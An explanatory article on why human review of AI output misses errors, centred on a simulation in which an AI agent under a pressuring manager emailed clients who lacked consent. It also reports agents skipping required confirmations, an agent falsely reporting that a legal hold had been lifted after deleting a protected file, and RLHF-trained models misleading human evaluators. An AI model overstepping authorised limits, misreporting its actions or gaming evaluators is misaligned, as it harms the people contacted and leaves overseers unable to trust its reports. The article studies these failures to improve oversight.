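# Human review of AI output: what a reviewer who trusts the model misses

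## What human review is supposed to do

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve, correct or reject a model's output before it takes effect. Organisations use it for marketing messages, software, medical reports and decisions about benefits or credit. They also use it for AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own with tools such as a contact database or an email account. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, though many expected people to move to a looser supervisory role later.

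In a hypothetical case, a retailer asks a language model to prepare a mailing about a spring sale. The model writes the text, fills in each customer's name and loyalty points, and picks 8,000 recipients from the customer database. An employee opens a dozen of the messages. The wording is friendly, the logo is in the right place, the discount matches the price list, and the points add up. She assumes the model left out customers who had opted out of marketing, so she approves the mailing without checking. The model had left none of them out, and 300 people who had opted out receive the message.

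### Approval before the output takes effect

Policies tend to use "human review" for several different roles a person can have in an automated process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If a mailing stays in the outbox until somebody approves it, that person is in the loop. If the mailing goes out at noon unless somebody stops it, the person is *on* the loop, monitoring a system that runs without them. Somebody who reads last month's mailings once a quarter is auditing, and can improve the next mailing but cannot recall the old ones. The distinction does not depend on how many hours pass before the review. A batch of letters that waits overnight for a reader is still reviewed in time, because nobody has received anything yet.

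*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and looks at aggregate results. This arrangement can handle large volumes, but the person notices harm to any one individual late. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq points out that advance approval may prevent an action, monitoring may detect it, and later remediation may only contain its effects. A policy that promises human review without further detail could mean any of these.

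Some of the confusion about the phrase "human in the loop" is historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, a person who authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, a person whose feedback helps to train the system. Somebody who labels training examples is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but does not approve actions before they happen.

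Review in the stricter sense happens just before a step that is hard to undo, such as sending a mailing or merging new code into the shared code that everyone else builds on. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the finished result, but they rarely watched the agent work. The paper calls the last stage "post hoc" review because it follows the agent's work, but a developer who reads the changes before merging them can still stop them. Practice varied a lot. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him or her to know exactly how the code worked, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo.

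When the output is a decision about a person, the review step is the point at which the decision becomes binding. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes this as the critical window, in which an operator can still prevent harm. One example is the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

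A system can require a person's approval for one decision and make the next without it. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that requires its driver to confirm each lane change but chooses routes by itself. Similarly, a mailing workflow can hold the text for approval but select the recipients automatically. "There is a human in the loop" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which decision the human has to approve.

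### Three expectations of one person

Organisations expect a reviewer to find errors, use judgement and take responsibility. Finding errors means checking the output against a reference, such as a price list or a patient's scan. Reviewers need judgement when no reference can show whether the output is right. For example, a sale announcement may be accurate and still be a bad idea in a town that flooded yesterday. Responsibility means that a named person is accountable for the result.

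There is a good case for giving these tasks to a person, because people know things about the situation that nobody gave to the model. IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* quotes Shawn Spooner, chief technology officer of the billboard company Billups, whose tool makes mock-ups of outdoor advertising from a client's specifications. If the tool places a Nike advertisement in a setting that has nothing to do with sport, the picture may look fine, but Spooner calls it "wrong by default", and his staff would recognise an error that the tool would miss. This is a practitioner's testimony and not a measurement, but the knowledge he describes is real and hard to write down in advance. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a critical analysis that draws on policing, accepts the same point for narrow tools. When a system produces a single score on a task with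 known accuracy, the official only has to decide whether the score makes sense given everything else they know, without redoing the calculation.

People can also stop an agent before it does something irreversible, such as deleting files, making an unauthorised payment or publishing private data. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot cover all such actions, because agents are meant to work without their designers listing every sequence of actions beforehand. A pause for approval takes minutes, which is a minor delay compared with losing a database.

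The third reason for human review is accountability. When a customer complains or a regulator investigates, somebody needs to explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was a bad one. A model can produce an explanation, but it has no job or professional licence to lose. Legislators have relied on this reason too. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

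Doing one of the three tasks does not ensure the others. A proofreader can find every misprint in a letter that should never be sent. A person can also have sound judgement but no power to act on it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and according to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Responsibility is the easiest task to separate from the other two, because an organisation can assign it with a signature box. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that make people responsible for preventing harm but withhold the means to do it, and treats the resulting illusion of control as the most serious way for oversight to fail. The EDPS adds that nobody should use the presence of a human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. In the retailer's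 case, the employee's name is on the approval, but the record omits the people who chose what her screen would show.

### What a reviewer checks, and how to score it

Most reviewers check the same standard characteristics on every output: format, tone, length, totals and whether the figures look plausible. An accounts clerk, for example, glances at the date, the supplier's name and the sum on each invoice. The habit is sensible because these properties are visible, quick to judge and often wrong in careless work, but it leaves out every rule that concerns something other than how the document looks. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated an asset manager whose AI agent sent performance updates to clients. Each email had a correctly computed return and a suitable closing. The breach was in who received the emails, and no single message showed it.

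The rule in that simulation and in the retailer's mailing concerns permission. An opt-out is a person's recorded refusal of a use of their data, as when a customer clicks "unsubscribe" under a newsletter. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of how AI agents comply with a manual of bank conduct rules, includes a typical version of the rule, which bans marketing to customers who have objected and comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Opting out differs from never having consented, but customer records often blur the two. In Voroshilov's simulated database, the consent field could hold "yes", "no", a blank or a note that the person had agreed verbally and somebody should confirm it. A blank records neither refusal nor permission, so where the law requires consent, the firm may not write to that person.

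A suppression list is a record of the people an organisation must not contact. If a former member asks a gym to stop sending offers, the gym should keep their address on this list. If it deleted the address and then bought a marketing list that contained it, nobody would know that the person had refused.

Rubber-stamping is approval given without an examination that could have led to rejection. A manager who ticks "select all" on thirty expense claims and presses "approve" is rubber-stamping, even if all the claims are honest. A long run of approvals does not prove rubber-stamping, because a manager who reads thirty honest claims carefully will also approve them all. The manager is rubber-stamping if a bad claim would not have changed what they did. According to Baum and Laux, a person who clicks without judgement is still in the loop, since nothing proceeds without the click, but is not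 overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight in less critical tasks, takes the same view of an approval step that people pass routinely. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that a human approved every output while getting no protection from those approvals.

Two numbers describe what a reviewer adds. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 invoices, of which 40 are wrong. The clerk fixes 30 of the 40, and also "corrects" 48 of the 960 that were right:

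- catch rate: 30 / 40 = 75%
- false override rate: 48 / 960 = 5%

Either number alone is misleading. A clerk who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100% but would bring the business to a halt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models rather than people as overseers, calls these numbers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and illustrates them with values of 99% and 58%. An overseer with those rates would catch almost every error but reject more than half of the good work.

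The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making* (2026) suggests the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as indicators. The error detection rate is close to the catch rate. Override frequency is cruder because it counts good and bad interventions together. The clerk above changed 78 of 1,000 invoices, an override frequency of 7.8%, and most of those changes were mistakes.

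### Two ways a wrong output gets through

A reviewer may catch few errors either because the material under review doesn't reveal them or because the reviewer doesn't examine it carefully. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether information is available and whether the overseer can notice it and interpret it correctly.

The retailer's employee had sample messages on her screen, but she needed to see the recipients checked against the suppression list. The text of an email doesn't show whether its recipient has opted out, so she could have read all 8,000 and found nothing. The recipients' names would not have helped much either, because they don't show who unsubscribed.

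In a second version of the case, the approval screen states in ordinary type that 300 recipients are on the suppression list, and the employee still clicks "approve", as she has every working day for a year. Perhaps she trusted the model too much and showed automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, or perhaps she had forty more mailings to clear before lunch. Telling her to concentrate might help here, but it would not have helped in the original version, where the screen didn't show this information. An organisation that responds to every missed error with a reminder to be careful will therefore sometimes address the wrong problem.

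Missed errors in long, fluent text are harder to classify. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* points out that to find an error in a summary or an analysis, the reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out independently. If the case file is attached, the reviewer can in principle find the error, but only by redoing much of the work that the model was meant to save. If the reviewer has only the summary, an omitted fact is as invisible as the opt-outs were. To tell the two failures apart, one can ask whether a suspicious reviewer with the same screen and a free afternoon would have found the mistake.

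## A worked case: correct emails sent to the wrong people

Voroshilov's September 2026 simulation quantifies the retailer's problem. An AI agent at a fictional company sent accurate, well-written emails, and in its worst run 94% of the recipients should not have received one. The agent sent them without anyone's approval, so the simulation does not measure human review directly. But the software logged every search and every recipient, so it is possible to work out what a reviewer would have seen.

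### The firm and the task

Meridian Bay Capital, the fictional company, is a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and an outside consultant who handles compliance two days a month. Voroshilov chose this profile because such a firm has the same legal duties as a global bank but hardly anyone to carry them out.

The agent's job was to send clients their quarterly performance updates. It could search the contact database, look up portfolio figures, open files in the firm's shared storage and send email, although the email tool only wrote to a log and nothing left the computer. A contact was eligible for an update if three conditions held:

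- the person was a current client;
- the firm had classified them as a professional investor, a legal category for institutions and wealthy individuals;
- they had consented to direct marketing.

The database held 415 synthetic contacts, and Voroshilov made the records messy on purpose. Ninety had only registered for an event, some had their investor category only in a free-text note, and fifteen addresses appeared twice with conflicting details. In the version used for the main results, only 14 of the 415 contacts were eligible.

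The agent's standing instructions came in two versions. One listed the three conditions in a single sentence, while the other mentioned only that the agent helps the team "with client communications and quarterly reporting". Neither mentioned privacy law. Voroshilov thinks small firms normally set up agents with instructions like the vague version, because the compliance officer knows the rules but hasn't written them down.

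Each run began with a short request to send the updates. Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a scripted manager complained that there were too few recipients, up to six times per run. The manager was mildly disappointed in the first message, wrote "I need a serious number by end of day" in the third, and by the sixth had come out of a bad partners' meeting and wanted one last try. No message told the agent to ignore a rule or named a group of people to add. If the agent asked whether it could include somebody, the manager left the decision to the agent with a reply like "Use your judgement". A more careful manager would have answered the question, so the script removed one natural chance to stop the mistake.

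### What the agent sent

Voroshilov recorded separately whether the agent widened its search, meaning that it looked for contacts without applying all three conditions, and whether it then emailed ineligible people it had found that way. The main runs used a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Conditions in the instructions | Complaints from the manager | Runs | Runs with a widened search | Runs that emailed ineligible people as a result | Recipients per run |
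|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stated | none | 10 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| stated | three | 15 | 15 | 2 | 14 or 31 |
| stated | six | 15 | 15 | 4 | 14 or 31 |
| left out | six | 15 | 15 | 13 | 0 to 220 |

When the conditions were left out, 13 of 15 runs contacted ineligible people. The largest run reached 220 people when only 14 were eligible, and the next two largest reached 115 and 72.

The paper's abstract reports breaches in 2 of 15 runs for the agent that knew the conditions, but those runs had three complaints. The fair comparison is between the two sets of runs with six complaints, where the agent breached in 4 of 15 runs with the conditions stated and 13 of 15 without them. The gap is still large, and if the instructions had made no difference, chance would produce one at least this wide in about 1 in 400 such comparisons.

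The abstract also overstates how many people had not consented. It puts the share of recipients without demonstrable consent at 94%, but the appendix breaks the 220 down differently:

- 14 were eligible;
- 131 had no demonstrable consent;
- 75 were ineligible for other reasons, presumably because they were not current clients or had no documented professional status.

So 206 people, or 94%, were outside the authorised audience, and 131, or about 60%, lacked demonstrable consent. Hong Kong's criminal penalty for marketing without consent, up to three years in prison, concerns only the 131. Voroshilov applied a strict standard and treated contradictory records as a failure, reasoning that the firm has to be able to prove its right to contact someone.

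When the agent had the conditions, it often defended them well. Voroshilov collected 108 passages, from thirty runs, in which the agent refused to stretch the rules. In one run it told the manager that "the size of the database is not the relevant measure". In another it left out three people whose consent had no date, although nobody had asked it to check dates. But it still widened its search in every run with repeated complaints, once retrieving 213 ineligible contacts. It usually looked at these people without writing to them.

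Voroshilov also examined which condition the agent dropped. In the main database, dropping the investor category would raise the pool from 14 people to 94, and dropping consent would raise it to 140. The agent dropped the category. In another version of the database, dropping the category would raise the pool only from 8 to 19, while dropping consent would raise it to 140. There the agent dropped consent in all fifteen runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition adds the most people when removed, regardless of its legal weight. The main database doesn't fit that explanation very well, because the agent kept consent even though dropping it would have added more people. The results in both databases would also fit an agent that drops consent only when nothing else will satisfy the manager. Under either explanation, a firm cannot tell from the model alone which condition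 the agent will drop, because that depends partly on the firm's own records.

### What a reader of the emails would find

Suppose a compliance officer had opened one of the 220 emails before it went out. It would have passed on every standard characteristic.

The officer would then need to know whether this person should receive the email, which depends on three fields in the contact database that don't appear in it. As with the retailer's mailing, the only way to find the breach is to compare the people who are about to receive the email with the people who are allowed to. Reading every message would not help.

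Voroshilov argues from this that reviewing outputs is "structurally incapable" of detecting the harm, even though Hong Kong's securities regulator requires such a review for high-risk uses. Voroshilov based this argument on what the emails contained and did not test it with a human reviewer.

The argument is convincing for a reviewer who sees only the text, but weaker for one who also sees the recipient list and knows the firm. In a company of 38 people, somebody might well wonder why an update meant for a handful of clients was going to 220 addresses, or recognise the name of a client who left last year. Consent problems are harder to spot, because few people remember who ticked a box on a form.

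A reader can also catch some errors involving recipients. In some of Voroshilov's runs, the agent put up to fifty addresses in one visible field, so every client could see who the others were. Anyone who opened the email would have noticed. The Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang made the same mistake on a much larger scale, as The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* reports. An employee asked an AI tool to write a program for a mass mailing but didn't ask it to hide the addresses. The program sent marketing emails in batches of 1,000 with every address visible, exposing the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. The employee had tested the program by checking its activity logs but hadn't looked at the test email, and the company had no procedure for a supervisor to check the work.

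An instruction to "check the output" would have helped only at Bee Cheng Hiang, where the test email would have revealed the error and the activity log did not. In the simulation, a reviewer would have had to check the agent's searches, because nothing in the emails would have revealed the problem.

Software that checks only the result can miss the same errors a person would. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to get an explicit yes from the customer before making a change. In one run with pushy customers, an agent built on Anthropic's small model Haiku skipped the confirmation in 13 tasks. The automatic scoring still gave it full marks in 8 of them because the final state of the database matched the expected one.

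### Why the agent's own record may not help

Voroshilov points out that a firm like Meridian Bay would normally keep only the sent emails. The firm would then be unable to tell a regulator how the agent had chosen its recipients. A record of the searches would provide that information. It would also have shown the widened searches in all 15 runs with vague instructions, including the two in which no ineligible person received an email.

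But a record is useful only if the reader compares each decision with the facts. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small AI models a queue of ten items, such as old files to delete. One file was under an active legal hold, an order to preserve it for a court case, so the model had to leave it alone. In half of the trials, an earlier file in the queue had also been under a hold, but the legal department had lifted that hold, so deleting the file was correct. In the other half, the earlier file was ordinary.

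Deleting the released file made the agents more likely to also delete the protected one. Safety fell in all 13 models, though the drop in the least affected model was too small to distinguish from chance. In the most affected, Nemotron-3.5, the share of trials without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. Every decision before the violation was correct, so an auditor looking for an earlier mistake will not find one.

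The agents' summaries could be misleading too. After deleting a file that was still on hold, one agent reported that it had found no conflicts and that the legal department had released the files. A reviewer who relied on that summary would see a reason for the deletion and approve it. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's current status next to it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model they tested. They note that this gives the agent the answer, and that a system with reliable status information could block the action itself. The same information would help a human reviewer, who could see "legal hold: active" beside the file name instead of relying on the agent's account.

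### Five lookups instead of 220 emails

The compliance officer at Meridian Bay could have found the problem with very little work. Suppose the officer picks five of the 220 recipients at random and looks up the consent field of each. In the largest run, 131 recipients had no demonstrable consent and 89 did. The officer misses the problem only if all five come from the 89:

(89/220) × (88/219) × (87/218) × (86/217) × (85/216) ≈ 0.01

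So five lookups have about a 1% chance of missing every consent violation, while reading all 220 emails always misses them. If the officer also checks client status and investor category, the chance of finding no violation drops to about one in two million, because all five recipients would have to be among the 14 eligible people.

Five lookups are enough here because so many of the recipients were wrong. In the retailer's mailing, where 300 of 8,000 recipients had opted out, five lookups would miss all of them about 83% of the time. Finding rare errors requires a larger sample or a check of the whole list.

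The calculation also assumes that the records are right. Even in the runs without pressure, between one and five recipients had a duplicate record with a conflicting consent or investor category. An officer who opened the record marked "yes" would have had no reason to look for a second one marked "no". Voroshilov counts these cases separately because the agent had searched correctly and the firm's data was at fault, although the person who receives the email has the same complaint in either case.

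### People who never agreed and people who refused

In the simulation, the agent sent marketing emails to 131 people without demonstrable consent. Some may have refused, but Voroshilov doesn't say how many of their records held a "no" and how many were blank or uncertain, so the number who had asked the firm to stop is unknown.

Ordinary customer databases often can't settle that question either, because they typically record permission to send text messages as a checkbox, according to *SMS Opt-In/Opt-Out Consent Record Architecture in Enterprise CRM Systems* (2026).

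The law treats people who never consented to marketing differently from people who refused it, and countries disagree more about the first group. Hong Kong requires consent before a firm uses someone's personal data for direct marketing. The United Kingdom generally requires it for marketing emails and texts to individuals. RPC's *ICO issues fines over electronic marketing breaches* describes an exception for people whose details a business obtained during a sale or negotiations for one. The business may write to them about its own similar products if it gave them a chance to refuse at the time and gives them another in every message. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act does not require prior consent for commercial email.

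Once a person objects, all of these laws require the marketing to stop:

- **European Union.** Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object to direct marketing at any time. The organisation must then stop using their data for that purpose, and it cannot argue that its own interests weigh more.
- **United States.** CAN-SPAM requires a working way to opt out, such as the unsubscribe links that *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) describes, and gives the sender ten business days to act on a request.
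- **Hong Kong.** Under the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, a person can tell a firm to stop at any time and free of charge, even after consenting. Ignoring the request carries the same maximum prison term as marketing without consent.

A firm can break both kinds of rule in one campaign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Legal Limits Of 'winback' Or 'reactivation' Marketing* (2026) describes how SpinTel, an Australian telecoms company, emailed former customers, some of whom had left up to 13 years earlier. The Australian regulator found at least 32,394 breaches. Most of the emails went to people who had given no effective consent, and a small number went to people who had withdrawn consent more than five business days earlier. Checking the addresses against an up-to-date suppression list would have caught only the emails in the second group.

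No regulator, court or company seems to have described an AI-assisted mailing that reached people who had opted out. Many similar cases that don't mention AI show how an opt-out gets lost before any reviewer could look it up. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) prosecuted the department store company Brown Thomas Arnotts after a fault in a supplier's software intermittently stopped customers from unsubscribing. Some customers told the company in person or by telephone that they no longer wanted its marketing, but they kept receiving it. The company pleaded guilty to five sample charges. Rijo (2026), in *Italy's Garante fines Barbuti €5,000 for texts sent after erasure request*, reports on a customer who emailed a deletion request to a company's online-shop inbox, got no reply and kept receiving promotional texts.

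A supplier can also be the weak point. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarises a US ruling against a debt collector that kept texting people after they had replied "STOP". The court found that the collector had never set up a procedure to ensure its supplier followed such requests. The messages were about debts, not marketing, but a retailer that sends its newsletters through another company also depends on that company following opt-out requests.

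In all three cases the person had clearly refused. If the refusal never reached the database behind the mailing, a careful reviewer who looked the person up would have found nothing wrong. Looking people up is much better than reading the emails, but a reviewer can only find refusals that somebody has recorded.

### Four controls and what each one did

Voroshilov tested four changes to the agent's set-up, all of them simple enough for a firm without security engineers:

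- **Purpose** repeats the authorised task and its conditions to the agent at every turn.
- **Permission** limits the search tool, so that the agent can only retrieve eligible contacts.
- **Proof** keeps a log that compares what the agent was allowed to do with what it did.
- **Persistence** checks each email just before it goes out and blocks it if the recipient is ineligible.

Permission and Persistence are deterministic checks. Ordinary software runs them as fixed rules, so they don't depend on the model applying the conditions or a reviewer remembering them.

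With all four controls in place, the agent with vague instructions and six complaints from its manager emailed no ineligible people in 15 runs. In 13 runs it emailed all 14 eligible contacts. In the other two it emailed fewer, once because it searched too narrowly and once because it excluded three people whose consent had no date. Voroshilov never saw a control block a legitimate email.

To find out which controls mattered, Voroshilov then removed some of them, a method that researchers call ablation.

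| Controls in place | Runs with a widened search | Emails blocked per run | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 of 15 | not applicable | 13 of 15 |
| all four | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Purpose, Proof and Persistence | 11 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Proof and Persistence | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 | 0 of 15 |

The last row is the best evidence for a check at the moment of sending. The agent tried to email ineligible people in every run, and the software stopped each attempt. But with blocking alone, the agent kept trying and took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under the full set of controls. In two runs it never emailed anyone, including the people it should have emailed.

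Voroshilov's conclusion that each control is sufficient by itself goes further than these tests support. No run used Permission alone, though it would very probably have worked, since an agent cannot write to people it cannot find. Proof only keeps a record and would not have stopped an email.

The evidence for Purpose is mixed. In the row without Permission, the final check never had to block anything, so the repeated reminder seems to have been enough. In the earlier runs, the agent's instructions stated the same conditions from the start, yet the agent committed a breach in 4 of 15. Repeating the conditions at every turn may work better than stating them once, but with so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. A firm that has to choose between a software check and a written instruction would be safer with the software check.

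### How far the result carries

Voroshilov calls the study an existence proof, which means it shows that this failure can happen, not how often it happens in real firms. The contacts, the company and the manager's complaints are invented, and a different script might have produced more breaches or fewer. Voroshilov also scored the results alone, developed the controls under test and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. But Voroshilov released the code and logs, so others can check the counts.

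The title claims that deployment practice, not model capability, determines compliance. The study can't really rule out capability, because it hardly varied the model. The only runs without DeepSeek's model were two with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and both ended early at a limit of 40 steps. In one, the model had emailed 28 ineligible people by then. The other ended with a message that the model would widen its search. These runs suggest that the problem is not limited to DeepSeek's model, but they don't show how often it occurs, and a more capable model might do better with the same vague instructions. Voroshilov did not test the controls on a second model.

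The design also leaves a gap. Every run with the vague instructions included six complaints from the manager, so nobody knows how the agent would have behaved if it had not known the conditions and the manager had been satisfied with the first result. Pressure probably accounts for part of the effect. When the agent knew the conditions and the manager asked only once to reach more people, it did not widen its search in any of five runs. *Concordat* reports a similar pattern with other models. When customers pushed, its standard agents broke the confirmation rule in 29 of 128 task-runs with Haiku and 13 of 50 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They never broke it when customers cooperated. A firm that tests its agent with a patient manager and a small mailing may therefore see none of the behaviour that appears under pressure.

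## Which errors a check can reveal

A review can find an error only if it includes the material that shows it. The compliance officer at Meridian Bay needed the contact database, because nothing was wrong with the emails themselves. A reviewer can see a wrong total on the invoice, but may have to count a set of loan decisions to see that they are biased.

### Where the evidence lies

| Where the evidence lies | Example | Would a check of standard characteristics reveal it? |
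|---|---|---|
| In the output | An invoice's total differs from the sum of its lines | Yes |
| In another record | A newsletter goes to someone on the suppression list | Only if the routine includes that record |
| In the process | An agent updates a price list correctly but also deletes last year's | No |
| In something absent | A hospital's discharge letter omits the patient's penicillin allergy | Only if the letter has a fixed field for allergies |
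| In a pattern across many outputs | A lender's model rejects applicants from one district more often than similar applicants elsewhere | No, because each decision looks reasonable |

A routine check reliably catches only some of the errors in the first row. A subtle flaw in an argument also appears on the page, but a reviewer who looks at tone, length and totals will probably miss it.

Omissions are harder to find than mismatches with a record. A reviewer can look up the name on a newsletter, but nothing in the discharge letter would remind them to think about penicillin. They need a list of what the letter should contain, preferably written before they read it.

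Errors in the process matter more now that agents do more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues list several that a finished document won't show: an agent may edit or delete files without reporting it, call a tool with the wrong settings, or misstate what the tool returned. If an agent deletes an old price list while making a new one, for example, a reviewer would need a log of the agent's actions to see the deletion, because the new list contains no trace of it.

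An error can leave evidence in more than one place. In the Hong Kong simulation, checking either the contact database or the search log would have revealed the error.

People often treat visible features of an output as signs of quality they can't see. According to the research that Mitchell and colleagues review, users take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A reviewer can see that a citation is there, but can only tell whether it supports the claim by reading the cited document.

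Checks also differ in how much a pass proves. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) separate formal checks, which are decisive within a fixed set of rules, from empirical ones, which observe how something performs. They put software tests in the empirical group because tests cover a lot but never everything. For decisions that affect people's rights, they add institutional checks. In the lending example, a count can show that the rejection rates differ, but someone with authority must still decide whether the difference is acceptable.

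### A simple model of detection

For a reviewer to stop an error, the evidence has to be in view, and the reviewer has to look at it, recognise the error and act. A simple model multiplies the probabilities of these steps:

catch rate = v × l × r × a

- v is the probability that evidence of the error is in view, either on the screen or in a record that the review procedure includes.
- l is the probability that the reviewer looks at the evidence, given that it is in view.
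- r is the probability that the reviewer recognises the error, given that they looked.
- a is the probability that the reviewer rejects or corrects the output, given that they recognised the error.

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, calculated over only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded, so the factors don't have to be independent. The model doesn't include luck, such as when a reviewer rejects a mailing because of its colour scheme and happens to protect the people who opted out.

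Suppose the evidence is always in view, the reviewer looks at it 40% of the time, recognises the error in 80% of those cases, and acts on 90% of the errors recognised. These numbers are an illustration, not measurements:

1 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288, or about 29%

If the reviewer looks twice as often, the catch rate doubles to about 58%. Perfect follow-through, which raises a from 0.9 to 1, brings it only to 32%. If v is zero, the catch rate is zero however diligent the reviewer is, as it was for the retailer's employee when her screen showed only sample messages.

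When a model makes several kinds of error, v is the share whose evidence the reviewer can see, so it is also the highest possible catch rate. If 60 of 100 errors are visible in the text and the other 40 only in a database that nobody opens, a perfect reviewer catches 60. With the other factors from the example, an ordinary reviewer catches about 17.

Raising one factor can also lower another. Adding twenty fields to the approval screen raises v, but the reviewer may then skip the one that matters. The value of l can also fall when errors are rare, because people stop expecting to find any.

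### What a spot check can miss

A reviewer who can't look up everyone may look up a random sample instead. If a share p of the recipients should not be on the list, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is about

(1 − p)^n

Take a mailing to 10,000 people, of whom 20 have opted out, so that p is 0.002.

| Recipients looked up | Chance of missing all 20 | Average number of opt-outs found |
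|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 500 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 2 |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3 |

A sample of 100 usually contains no opt-outs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs to look up about 1,500 people. (The formula assumes the same name can be drawn more than once. If it can't, the number is about 1,390.) The required sample is roughly 3 divided by p, the opt-out rate. In the retailer's mailing, where nearly 4% of recipients had opted out, about 80 lookups would have been enough.

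A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 100 random lookups find no problem, the reviewer can be reasonably confident only that the violation rate is below about 3%, which is 300 people in a mailing of this size.

A reviewer who looks up 1,500 recipients finds three of the 20 opt-outs on average. If they remove only those three, the other 17 people still get the email. The sample is useful for deciding whether to stop the mailing and check the whole list, which software can do in moments.

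The calculation holds only if the reviewer recognises every violation in the sample. A reviewer who misses half of them needs about 3,000 lookups for the same 95% chance.

It also assumes that the sample is random, and the first hundred names in a file are not a random sample. If the 20 people all came from a branch office whose contacts somebody added at the end of the file, the first hundred names will include none of them. A reviewer who knows about that import is more likely to find them by starting there than by sampling at random.

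### Why wrong answers can look right

Training makes a model's mistakes less likely to show up as clumsy wording or odd totals, as a fair number would if they were scattered at random. Developers commonly adjust language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare sample answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. This rewards what evaluators approve of, so if they like a confident tone and miss an invented statistic, an answer containing both can score well.

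In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests and run the code. None of the reviewers knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

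In a pilot for the programming task, reviewers tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases. To imitate this check, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the official set. For the questions, they tried one reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and another based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users.

RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues report how often people approved wrong outputs. Converted into catch rates, their results are:

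| Task and training reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

In the first of these set-ups, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers after RLHF, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort doesn't explain the drop. In terms of the detection model, they looked just as hard but recognised fewer errors. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers usually look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and its wrong programs were harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the official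 tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages very short. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it would be unsurprising if it learned to persuade instead.

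Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on chatbot preferences with a newer model, gave both models the full passage and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. They conclude that the missing text fully explains the original effect in that version, but their results don't quite support this. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the misleading behaviour did not return, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too.

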